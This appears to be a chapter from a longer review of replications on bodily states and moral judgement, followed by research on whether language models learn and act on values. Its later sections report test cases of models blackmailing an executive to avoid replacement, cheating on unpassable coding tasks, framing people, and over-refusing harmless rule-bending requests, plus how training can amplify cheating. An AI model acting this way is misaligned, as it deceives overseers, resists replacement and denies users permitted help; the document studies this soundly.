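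*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) combined 11 direct replications with 1,137 people in total. The bitter drink did disgust people, with an average rating of 5.8 out of 7. But their moral judgements were only 0.10 standard deviations harsher than those of people who drank water, and 0.05 milder than those of people who drank punch. Neither difference was statistically significant. The original experiment had also found a particularly strong effect in political conservatives, but it included only 19 of them, and the replications didn't confirm that finding.

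Defenders of the effect expect it mainly in people who don't suspect a link between the drink and the stories. Ghelfi and colleagues could check this for 933 people, whom they had asked what they thought the study was about. After adjustment for other differences, the average ratings were:

| | Bitter drink | Fruit punch | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not guessed the purpose | 72.4 | 72.2 | 67.9 |
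| Had guessed at least part of it | 70.4 | 71.3 | 74.0 |

Among people who hadn't guessed the study's purpose, the bitter drink did lead to harsher judgements than water, as the defenders predicted. But fruit punch had almost the same effect, and few people find fruit punch disgusting. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that any flavoured drink might have this effect. The comparison is also less secure than the main result because the drink affected who guessed. About 61 per cent of people given the bitter drink guessed at least part of the purpose, compared with 39 per cent of those given water, so the groups who hadn't guessed were no longer randomly assigned.

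A recent experiment with smells is equally hard to interpret. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scents of right and wrong*, had 36 students judge acts such as stepping on a kitten's tail while they smelled fish, strawberry or plain water. The students judged harm to people and animals more harshly with the fish than with the strawberry, but not significantly more harshly than with water. Their judgements of disgusting acts, such as drinking urine, didn't change reliably, even though disgust should affect these judgements most on some theories.

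Li and colleagues also tested 93 preschool children and found an effect only in the 28 four-year-olds. Compared with water, the fish smell raised the children's ratings by almost the same amount for harmful acts (0.26 points) as for disgusting ones (0.23). Yet the researchers report no overall effect of smell and a significant difference between the two kinds of act, which is nearly the reverse of what those averages suggest.

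### Clean hands

If disgust makes people harsher, washing might make them more lenient or relieve their guilt. In 2006 Chen-Bo Zhong and Katie Liljenquist reported a "Macbeth effect", named after Lady Macbeth's attempts to wash imagined blood from her hands. In one experiment, 27 people copied out a story in which the narrator either helped or sabotaged a colleague, and those who copied the sabotage story then found cleaning products more desirable. In another, 45 people recalled something unethical they had done, and some then cleaned their hands with a wipe. Only 41 per cent of those who used the wipe agreed to help a student with her research, compared with 74 per cent of the others, perhaps because cleaning their hands had relieved some of their guilt.

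Brian Earp and three colleagues repeated the copying experiment in Britain, the United States and India in 2014. Each of their samples was several times larger than the original, and none showed the effect.

In 2008 Schnall, Jennifer Benton and Sophie Harvey tested the effect of cleanliness on moral judgement in two experiments with about 40 people each. In one, people who had unscrambled sentences containing words such as "pure" judged moral wrongs 0.60 standard deviations less harshly than people who had not. In the other, people who had washed their hands after watching the *Trainspotting* scene judged them 0.85 standard deviations less harshly than people who had not washed. When David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan repeated the experiments in 2014 with 208 and 126 people, both effects were almost exactly zero. Schnall objected that many people in the replications had given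 the most severe rating, which left little room for a difference to appear. Johnson and his colleagues reanalysed the data to allow for this and still found no effect.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether cleanliness makes moral judgements harsher or milder. In 2010 Zhong and two other colleagues published *A clean self can render harsh moral judgment*, whose title states the opposite of Schnall's finding. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025) describes an experiment in which a cleaning product raised students' ratings whether they judged themselves or someone else. It raised philosophers' ratings when they judged themselves but lowered them when they judged someone else. Such differences might be real, but small samples often produce them by chance.

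Spike Lee and Norbert Schwarz ran an experiment, described in *The Bitter Truth about Morality*, in which people told a lie by voicemail or by email. Those who had lied aloud then preferred mouthwash, while those who had typed the lie preferred hand sanitiser. In 2021, Lee and Schwarz published the most ambitious defence of the cleansing research. They argued that wiping something off the body helps people separate themselves mentally from a past experience, whether or not it was immoral, and that the replications and meta-analyses, taken together, supported the effect. Robert Ross and three colleagues replied that publication bias and flexible analysis had probably inflated the average effects in the meta-analyses, and that preregistered replications had found no effect. Their reply is convincing about the evidence, though Lee and Schwarz's theory could still be right about some effects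 of washing.

### Warm cups, power poses and smiles

People often cite experiments on social feelings and behaviour as evidence for the same general idea, though these experiments did not test moral judgement. In 2008 Lawrence Williams and John Bargh had 41 people briefly hold a cup of hot or iced coffee and then judge a stranger. Those who held the hot coffee judged the stranger to be warmer and kinder. In a second experiment, 53 people held a hot or cold pad, and those with the hot pad more often chose a reward for a friend rather than for themselves. Dermot Lynott and colleagues repeated the pad experiment with 861 people in 2014 and found no effect. In 2019 Christopher Chabris and colleagues repeated both experiments with samples more than three times the original size and found neither effect.

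Research on posture has a similar history. In 2010, Dana Carney and two colleagues had 42 people hold either expansive "power poses" or contracted ones. They reported that those in the power poses felt more powerful, took more risks and showed hormonal changes. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues tried this with 200 people in 2015, the power poses made people feel more powerful but had no effect on their hormones or risk-taking.

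The evidence on facial expressions is better. In 1988 Fritz Strack and two colleagues asked people to hold a pen in their teeth, which produces something like a smile, or in their lips, which prevents one. Those with the pen in their teeth rated cartoons 0.82 points funnier on a ten-point scale. In 2016, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment with 1,894 people and found a difference of 0.03 points. Strack objected that the replications had filmed the participants, which might have made them self-conscious.

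Researchers on both sides then jointly designed the Many Smiles study, published in 2022, which had 3,878 participants in 19 countries. People felt somewhat happier when they copied a smiling face or moved their own face into a smile, but the result for the pen was inconclusive. So the body probably can affect how someone feels, but the study didn't test whether feeling happier changed people's moral judgements.

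### The hungry judges

The best-known finding about hunger comes from real decisions. In 2011 Shai Danziger (not the Danziger who studied people born without pain) and his colleagues examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65 per cent again after a meal break. The study did not measure hunger and could not separate the effect of food from that of rest, but many people concluded from it that a prisoner's freedom depends on how hungry the judge is.

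The comparison assumes that cases heard late in a session are as strong as those heard at the beginning. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and found that this was wrong. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last, and they won about 15 per cent of their cases, compared with 35 per cent for the others. Danziger's team replied that the decline remained when they controlled for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

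Andreas Glöckner showed in 2016 that the share of requests granted could fall before a break even if judges never got hungry. Granting a request took about seven minutes on average, and refusing one took about five. A judge with six minutes left before lunch might therefore hear a case that looks like an easy refusal but postpone one that looks promising. The last cases before lunch would then be mostly refusals, and the first ones afterwards would include the promising cases she postponed. Glöckner's simulations produced much of the pattern in this way. Hunger may still have had an effect, but we can't tell how large it was from the size of the fall.

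### A hand in ice water

In *Experiencing Physical Pain Leads to More Sympathetic Moral Judgments* (2015), Xiao, Zhu and Luo had Chinese students hold one hand in ice water or warm water. The students then judged the classic Heinz dilemma, in which a man steals an unaffordable drug to save his dying wife. Those who had been in pain thought the theft more acceptable, by about 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment (128 students) and nearly 1 in the second (120 students). They also described themselves as more empathetic.

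Xiao and colleagues concluded that feeling pain helps people understand what others suffer. But the effect of the students' pain did not differ significantly between the version of the story in which Heinz's wife was in great pain and the version in which her illness was painless. If understanding others' suffering were the whole explanation, we would expect a larger effect when she was in pain. Xiao and colleagues think the students were responding to the couple's need in general.

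Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, also used ice water but found the opposite result. Participants judged various offences while holding a hand in ice water, imitation vomit or room-temperature water. Those with a hand in ice water judged most harshly, particularly when the offences were moderate. This wasn't a direct replication, since people were still in pain as they answered and the offences were less sympathetic than Heinz's theft. Both results might be real if pain makes people irritable while it lasts and sympathetic afterwards. Xiao and colleagues also describe a study in which people in pain from a laser made less fair offers when dividing money with someone else.

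In different experiments, pain has made people more lenient, harsher or more selfish. The simplest way to learn more would be to repeat the Heinz experiment with several hundred people and a plan registered in advance.

### Results that fared better

In 2019, Jessica Tracy, Conor Steckler and Gordon Heltzel gave people ginger, which reduces nausea, to weaken the disgust that an act itself produced, rather than adding disgust from an unrelated source as the other disgust experiments did. People who took ginger found things such as bodily fluids less disgusting than people who took a placebo. In two further experiments, people who took ginger also judged "purity" violations, such as unusual sexual or eating practices, less harshly. In another, ginger only removed the usual difference in moral judgements between people who pay close attention to their bodies and people who don't.

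This is probably the best experimental evidence that a bodily reaction contributes to moral judgement. As predicted, the effects appeared only for moderately severe purity violations. Such acts disgust people physically, so the results are weak evidence about judgements of fraud or assault.

Lasting differences between people are also easier to find than momentary effects. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data on 72,443 people and found that those who are easily disgusted judge moral wrongs more harshly, with a correlation of 0.23. But strictness may cause the disgust, since, as Landy and Goodwin point out, someone who is strict about rules may be quicker to notice unwashed bodies and dog mess on the pavement. Disgust also does not seem to be special, since *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports that sensitivity to many other feelings predicts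 moral judgements too. It also reports that people who are easily disgusted give more extreme ratings of things that have nothing to do with morality.

In 2016, Johnson and a larger group directly tested whether incidental disgust matters only for people who are aware of their bodies. They found no evidence that bodily awareness made a difference, as Ghelfi and colleagues report. Defenders of the disgust effect often say that it is limited to people with this awareness, as in Schnall's later experiments, and the ginger results give this reasonable idea some support.

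### What the failures rule out

The replications are strong evidence against the claim that irrelevant bodily states have large effects on adults' moral judgements. Ghelfi and colleagues' results are consistent with a bitter drink making people's judgements harsher than water does by up to about a quarter of a standard deviation, but not with the very large effect in the original experiment. Small effects, or effects in a few kinds of people, remain possible.

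We can learn much less from the failed replications about feelings caused by the act itself. When a woman hears that a man has beaten his dog, the beating may make her feel sick, and that feeling may be part of why she condemns him. An experimenter who sprays a bad smell in the room adds a second, unrelated feeling without removing the first. If she can tell the two apart, her judgement shouldn't change much. The failed replications therefore don't refute emotion-based theories of moral judgement, though those theories have lost evidence that their supporters often cited.

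Other experiments challenge the idea that disgust at an act determines how people judge it morally. Landy and Goodwin describe one in which a character could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. People's answers depended more on which choice they thought would do less harm than on whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy. In another, people judged a dinner guest who spat into a napkin. Their moral judgements were more closely related to whether they thought anyone was badly affected than to how disgusting they found the act. This result fits poorly with Nichols's interpretation of his own example of a spitting guest.

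The theory that bodily rewards shape values in childhood is separate from the claim that passing bodily states change moral judgements. A child who burned her hand on a stove avoids hot stoves for years, whether or not her hand hurts today. If she came to care about her brother partly because his crying distressed her, that care needn't weaken when she is well fed. A value that changed with every smell and missed meal would hardly be the lasting disposition that the theory is meant to explain. Keramati and Gutkin's theory of homeostasis implies that hunger changes the value of food, but not that it makes theft seem more or less wrong.

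To test the developmental claim, researchers would have to spend many years following children whose bodily rewards differ. An experiment that disgusts students for ten minutes can't test it, and neither can Li and colleagues' study of preschoolers, which also tested only the effect of a passing smell. The claim may still be true, but it has to rest on other evidence, such as studies of the few people with early brain damage.

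The failures also weaken one argument that a language model's moral judgements are defective because it has no body. If the state of the stomach and skin constantly changed human moral judgement, a model's judgements would lack an influence present in nearly every human one. The experiments meant to show this mostly failed, so anyone who thinks a model's judgements are defective for lack of a body needs a different reason.

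## Can language models learn usable value concepts from text?

If text can teach a model what cruelty or loyalty is, the model's judgements should show that it has a usable concept of it. The model should sort new cases roughly as people do, handle exceptions, and use the concept to guide a choice when asked. A model could meet this modest standard without knowing how pain feels, and meeting it wouldn't show that the model acts on the concept unprompted.

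### What predicting text rewards

People write about what they wanted and feared, whom they admired, and what they wish they had done differently. Obituaries, divorce petitions, restaurant reviews and letters to advice columns are full of such evaluations, and novels include those of fictional characters. A language model can't predict this writing well unless it can predict what the writers will approve of.

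Take the idea that someone may break a promise to save a life. Suppose Tom promised to meet his sister at the station and never turned up. In half the stories that begin this way he stayed at home to watch football, and in the other half he was driving an injured cyclist to hospital. His sister is still angry the next day in nine out of ten of the football stories, but in only one out of ten of the hospital stories. During pretraining, a network incurs a penalty for each prediction:

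penalty = −log₂(probability it gave to what actually came next)

A network that has learned only that breaking promises is wrong can't tell the two kinds of story apart, so the best it can do is give anger a probability of one half every time, for a penalty of 1. A network that also uses Tom's reason can put anger at 90 per cent in one case and 10 per cent in the other, which lowers its average penalty to about 0.47. Training adjusts the network to reduce this penalty, so it favours internal machinery that distinguishes good reasons from bad ones.

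Real stories vary in many more ways. The sister may still be angry if Tom could easily have phoned, or if an ambulance was already on its way. Even when she forgives him, he usually apologises. To predict all of this, a network has to represent that people rely on promises, that a life matters more than a wait on a platform, and that Tom still owes her an explanation. These points make up most of the explanation anyone could give for the exception.

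A network could do well on the simple version just by learning to associate the word "hospital" with forgiveness. This shortcut would also lead it to predict forgiveness for a Tom who went to the hospital to flirt with a nurse. We can only rule this out by testing models on cases where the shortcut and the concept lead to different predictions, or by examining their internal workings.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied the internal components of 14 small models, half of them base models with no post-training. They used pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. They copied the activity of single components from one version to the other to find the ten in each model that most changed its moral verdict. On 400 scenarios from a standard ethics test, removing these components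 reduced the difference between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39 per cent. Removing ten random components reduced it by 1 to 3 per cent.

The same components contributed about as much when the models judged rude remarks, risky shortcuts and ugly murals. This partly fits the worry, raised by Nichols's account, that a model might treat cruelty like bad manners. But the models could tell the standards apart. When Liga and colleagues had them complete a sentence about what kind of matter each phrase raised, the models favoured the human annotators' answer 81 to 92 per cent of the time. They also often treated a harm to others as worse than the same harm to oneself. Since the base models shared the general pattern, training to predict text seems enough to produce much of this mechanism.

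### Millidge on values as linguistic concepts

Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, argued in 2023 that people acquire their values in a similar way. In his account, the cortex learns largely by prediction, as a language model does, and picks up concepts such as fairness and duty from years of talk. The brain's reward system then labels these concepts as good or bad. The labels spread to associated concepts, so someone who likes one policy and often hears it mentioned with another will come to like the second, even if the two have no logical connection.

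Millidge thinks human values are mainly linguistic concepts, loosely tied to innate drives. In his account, hunger and cold determine what people do when they are starving or freezing, but innate rewards are too sparse to settle most decisions in a comfortable life. People then rely on their sense of what they should do, which they absorbed from their culture. He calls the account speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

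If he is right, a network that learns from the same culture's writing should form much the same value concepts, and this should be the easiest part of alignment. It is harder to train the model to pursue those concepts and to make sure they hold up when something searches for cases where they fail. A machine might even have an advantage over people, because it could learn the values people profess without the appetites that lead people to act against them.

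Steven Byrnes, whose theory of social instincts gives innate circuits a much larger role, objected that someone who is warm and fed still wants to impress her friends. He puts that wish in the same category as hunger. If he is right, innate rewards aren't sparse even in a comfortable life. Millidge agreed that status is a primary reward but replied that culture determines what earns it, so the same drive can lead one person to become a monk and another to become a banker.

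Byrnes also doubted that words matter so much, because some people can't put their values into words, and a person can value one meaning of a word without valuing another. Millidge replied that he meant "linguistic" to cover abstract concepts in general, which language mostly matches and shapes. This broader definition makes his view more plausible but weakens the inference to language models, because people might form some of those concepts from experience that they never write down.

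Another critic pointed out that the values people put into words may be the ones that spread best rather than the ones they hold most deeply. A man may write that his career comes first and still leave work early every day to see his daughter. A model that learns from what he writes will misjudge his values, though novels and diaries by people who notice such discrepancies would partly correct the error.

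Millidge's account seems to explain where the content of human values comes from better than it explains what makes people hold them. The people born without pain described earlier learn from others which injuries hurt, so language can supply a great deal of content. But the two adults with early prefrontal damage presumably heard the usual moral talk as children and still reasoned poorly about moral problems, which suggests that exposure to moral language isn't always enough, even for a human brain.

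### Heylighen on likely words

Heylighen agrees that models absorb human values from text, though he thinks they have no drive of their own. He explains that a model writes one likely word after another. After "Killing innocent people is", "wrong" is far more likely than "a type of motor sport", because most authors write what their readers will find acceptable. A model that imitates them will therefore give ethical answers by default.

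Heylighen also thinks that a model needs these values to be intelligent. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 500 words, and no computer could evaluate them all. A model has to go straight to the few that are relevant, and he argues that human values are part of what makes an answer relevant. He concludes that knowledge and values can't be separated in a language model, unlike in stories about an AI that turns people into paperclips. In his view, a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest human flesh as a raw material.

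The conclusion is too strong. A burglar needs to know what homeowners treasure to search a house efficiently, but he doesn't have to respect it. A model's predictions also depend on the preceding text. If a passage opens in the voice of a swindler, a cruel next line may be the best prediction, and a model that has learned to portray kindness well has probably learned to portray cruelty too. Heylighen himself makes a possible exception for models trained on commentaries on the paperclip story, and Marks and colleagues' example of Claude Opus 4 showed that a model can learn a plan to make paperclips from such stories. So text can supply the concepts, but something else has to determine which of them a model favours.

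### From Delphi to an advice column

Early attempts to teach machines ethics trained them to predict what people would say. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang and colleagues trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdworker judgements of everyday situations. It modelled common intuitions well, but its training data mixed several kinds of judgement. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique, points out that Delphi rated drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is medical advice, and that its answer that Mormons should not drink coffee is a religious rule.

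*Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and we wouldn't say it understood arithmetic. The comparison works less well for ethics, where the only standard is what people would accept after thinking hard. But it still shows why matching people's judgments on familiar cases is weak evidence of understanding.

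In 2025, Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and two colleagues published a study comparing GPT-4o's moral advice with that of an expert instead of a crowd. They asked the model for advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

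This is good evidence that a model can give moral advice that ordinary readers respect, on problems much messier than trolley problems. It is weaker evidence of expertise, since the readers were not experts and may have liked how the advice sounded. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* raises this objection to an earlier study that had people compare ten answers from ChatGPT with ten from undergraduates. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also urged caution about such tests because the column's questions are so difficult.

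### Do models handle exceptions?

A law-abiding woman who wouldn't smuggle medicine for a stranger might do it for her own child. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether details like this also change models' judgements. They gave 22 models 302 difficult dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. They then rewrote the dilemmas to spell out the benefit of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or make the victims the reader's family. To avoid measuring quirks of phrasing, they asked each question 60 times, in three formats and with the options in both orders.

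Most models followed the rule in the original version, and nearly all became more willing to break it when the context gave them more reason to. The shifts were mostly between 5 and 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of similar size. People moved most when the victims were family (12 points) and least when the text spelled out the benefit (8 points), while most models responded most to the benefit. The models therefore respond to the right kinds of consideration but favour family less than people do, which many of us would count as a virtue in a public official.

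The models agreed poorly with people on particular dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer sorted answers into breaking the rule, keeping it and undecided, and even the models that came closest to people matched them on only 35 to 65 per cent of the 20 dilemmas. But the researchers had chosen dilemmas on which people are torn, so these figures are weak evidence of how well models match people in ordinary cases.

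Models do much worse when an exception requires them to help someone break a rule. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), users asked seven families of models for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. The models declined in 75 per cent of cases, even when the request involved nothing dangerous and the model discussed what was wrong with the rule. The models seem to have the relevant concept without using it to decide how to reply. Post-training is a likely cause, since it teaches models to refuse many requests that involve breaking rules, and wrongly refusing is usually safer for a company than wrongly helping.

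### Wording, culture and choice of model

A usable concept should also lead to the same judgment when someone tells the same story differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* with 2,939 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models chose among five verdicts, including that the writer was at fault and that nobody was.

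Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts. That is about what we would expect from chance, because the models gave different verdicts on 4 to 13 per cent of posts when given the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view, or in the first person without the forum's usual language, altered 24.3 per cent. Verdicts also put more blame on writers who mentioned that their friends thought they had overreacted. Writers who insisted they had done nothing wrong often received harsher verdicts as a result.

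How the models were asked mattered even more. On a sample of 1,200 stories, two structured sets of instructions led to the same verdict only 67.6 per cent of the time. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva also let the models answer freely, all three verdicts matched in 35.7 per cent of cases. Some of that drop probably comes from sorting the free answers into five categories, because two people who sorted a deliberately difficult sample by hand agreed on only 66 per cent of it. The verdicts were least stable when the quarrel was ambiguous. People's verdicts on such quarrels would probably shift too, but a shift this large makes it hard to treat any one verdict as the model's judgement.

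Newer models may judge moral dilemmas more consistently. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models each gave the same verdict on both wordings of a dilemma in at least nine of ten pairs, though ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate. When only the demographic details of the people involved changed, GPT-5.5 changed its verdict in two of ten cases, or in one if it reasoned first. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) used a harder test, which surrounded the morally relevant facts in 1,000 stories with irrelevant detail. Its conclusions about the eight models tested are optimistic, although the added detail changed how many relevant facts they listed.

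Text also over-represents some people's values. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three leading models' advice on personal dilemmas with survey data from ten countries. Overall, the advice was more individualist than the local population, most of all for Nigeria. This was especially true of advice on marriage and the roles of men and women, but advice on authority at work was more collectivist than the population. Japan was the only country where the models were too collectivist overall, apparently because they had learned an old stereotype of the Japanese. Asking in the local language made Claude more collectivist and Gemini more individualist, and made no difference to GPT-5.4, so translating the question doesn't reliably correct the bias.

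Models don't agree with one another either. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked each of two OpenAI models 1,000 times whether to divert a trolley and another 1,000 times whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop it.

| | Would divert the trolley | Would push the man |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 99.2% | 40.1% |

Both models come from one company and presumably learned from similar text, so much of the gap probably comes from post-training or the way they reason. Models also tend to be more uniform than people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that larger models share people's preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare, but follow them almost every time, while people are divided.

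These failures cluster around ambiguous quarrels, point of view, cultures that the text represents badly, and requests that models have learned to refuse. If the lack of a body were the main problem, we would expect more errors about pain, touch and fear. But few of these tests checked for that pattern, so they could have missed it.

### Barnett and the genie

Long before these tests, people who worried about AI told stories about wishes. In one by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a man asks a genie to get his mother out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out. He didn't specify that he wanted her alive and unhurt, or mention many other things that people value but would never think to list.

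Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 was evidence against the fear behind this story. Anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a verdict about as good as an ordinary person's. It also generally did what users meant rather than what they wrote. Barnett's claim is that GPT-4 gave its verdicts on request, in a form that engineers could build into another system. This is a stronger claim than that the model understands human values, because a system could understand them and still lie about them or stay silent.

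MIRI's researchers replied that they had never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values. Nate Soares wrote that "the hard bit is in making it care." MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, illustrates the difference between understanding and caring with contraception. People who learn that natural selection made sex pleasant for the sake of reproduction don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent, because they can understand natural selection's "goal" without wanting to serve it.

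Barnett accepted this point and did not claim that GPT-4 cares about anything. He complained that MIRI had expected both problems to be hard. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a talk the next year he called Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom a fairly realistic picture of AI. The broom floods the room because Mickey told it only to fill a cauldron.

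Barnett seems right on this historical question. Engineers can now get a reasonable verdict on most everyday outcomes by asking a model, without first writing down a definition of human welfare. The tests of wording and culture show that these verdicts are uneven, but they don't show that models fail as the genie did, on a case that no one finds difficult.

MIRI's reply is also right that GPT-4's moral answers can't establish that it cares about acting morally, since a con man could give the same answers. Barnett's evidence that models do what users mean is more relevant here than their moral verdicts, because it concerns behaviour. However, most of it came from chatbots that answered one request at a time and had little to gain by doing anything else.

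A model's mistakes become more dangerous if engineers use its verdicts as the target for a powerful planner. Suppose the model wrongly approves one terrible plan in a thousand. Someone who asks it about ten terrible plans has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing this mistake. A planner that searches a million terrible plans for the one with the highest approval will find about a thousand mistakes, and it may well rank one of them above every good plan. If the planner also writes the descriptions, it can choose the point of view that wins approval, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that this would often work. An average person's judgement is good enough for advice about a quarrel with a sister, but such a planner would need a judge that makes far fewer mistakes.

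## What makes a language model act on the values it has learned?

In most of today's agents, one network both judges and acts, whereas a planner that asks a language model for verdicts keeps the two apart. The network acts by writing, because other software sends the emails and runs the code it writes. Concepts learned from text can therefore directly affect what the agent does. Suppose a network has learned from thousands of novels that a desperate clerk is more likely than a calm one to forge a signature. When it represents a clerk in a story as desperate, it becomes more likely to write that the clerk forges one. In the same way, if it represents the AI agent whose part it is writing as desperate, it becomes more likely to forge a signature as that agent, and other software then sends the forged document.

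If Marks and colleagues are right, post-training mostly selects and refines the character the network plays. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a rater or an automatic check scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

Suppose a model cheats in 10 per cent of its attempts at a coding task. It always passes the tests when it cheats, but only a third of the time when it doesn't, so a quarter of its successes come from cheating. If training makes it imitate its successes, it will cheat in 25 per cent of attempts in the next round, then in 50, 75 and 90 per cent in the rounds after that. It may still be able to identify this as cheating throughout. Real training is more complicated, and developers penalise the cheating they notice. But credit assignment also applies to the thoughts that came before an act, as in shard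 theory, so training can strengthen a belief that excused a shortcut along with the shortcut itself.

### Steering desperation

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. They then recorded the network's internal activity as it processed the stories, and calculated a pattern for each emotion:

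emotion vector = average activity for that emotion's stories − average activity across all the emotions

They also removed patterns that are common in emotionally neutral text. Researchers can measure how active a vector is or strengthen it artificially, which they call steering.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the number giving the dose is changed, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose gets more dangerous. The vectors track whichever emotion matters for the text at hand. When Claude writes a story, for example, they track the characters' feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that would correspond to a mood, but the model can use earlier parts of a conversation to infer what a character was feeling.

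To test whether the vectors affect choices, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, enough to take it from being chosen half the time to 77 per cent of the time against the same alternative. Strengthening the "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points.

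The same vectors changed how the model behaved in tests of misconduct. In one test, the model manages a company's email and learns that an executive who is about to replace it is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised this rate and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Moderate anger also led to more blackmail, but at high levels the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Weakening "nervous" increased blackmail too, much as a weak fear response might in psychopathy.

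In the second test, researchers gave the model programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. The "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheating solution passed. Strengthening this vector made the model cheat more, while strengthening the "calm" vector made it cheat less. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated amid outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened "desperate", it cheated about as much, but its written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, so a reader could have missed what was driving the cheating.

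These experiments are good evidence that a state learned from text can cause a model to act without any bodily reaction. They also give some reason to doubt that emotion would make models behave better, since desperation made this one behave worse. The effect of an emotion seems to depend on what the model has learned about how people in that state behave.

None of this shows that Claude feels desperate. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose ideas about a character's emotions affect the performance. As Sofroniew and colleagues point out, the same method could find a vector for hunger or soreness, which would show only that the model has the concept. Even the causal results show only what the vectors do, and a state could have the same effects without being felt.

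### Trading points for pain

In 2024 Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues tested whether mentioning pain could change a model's choices. Several models played a game in which the stated goal was to score as many points as possible. In some versions, the rules said that the highest-scoring option would cause the model pain of a certain intensity. In others, they said that a lower-scoring option would give it pleasure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were among the models that gave up points in at least one version once the stated intensity passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain however mild the rules said it was.

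Nothing happened to the models no matter which option they picked. They may have given up points to avoid pain because people in their training text make similar trade-offs, or because post-training had taught them to be cautious whenever a prompt mentions suffering. The experiment shows that the idea of pain can weigh against an instruction in a model's choices, but it can't show that the pain was bad for the model.

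The later work on emotion vectors improves on this method because the researchers changed the model's internal state without changing the wording. The "blissful" result suggests that something like the idea of pleasure can make an option more attractive. Sofroniew and colleagues expect models to also represent hunger, fatigue and physical discomfort, but they studied emotions because assistants express emotions far more often.

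### Teaching a model why

Steering works only while someone adds the vector, so developers need training that changes the model's behaviour permanently, including in situations the training didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4. Their tests gave the model a goal and an opportunity to pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It took the opportunity 22 per cent of the time on average. The table gives the size of each set of training examples in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

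| What the added examples contained | Millions of tokens | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists a similar temptation | 30 | 15% |
| An AI resists and discusses its values | 30 | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 | 1% |

Training on examples of the right behaviour improved the model's conduct a great deal when the examples gave reasons, but thousands of examples without reasons did little. In one set of examples, the model only advised users about their problems, yet it afterwards behaved better when it had to act alone with access to email. The quality of the reasons seems to have mattered, since misconduct rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

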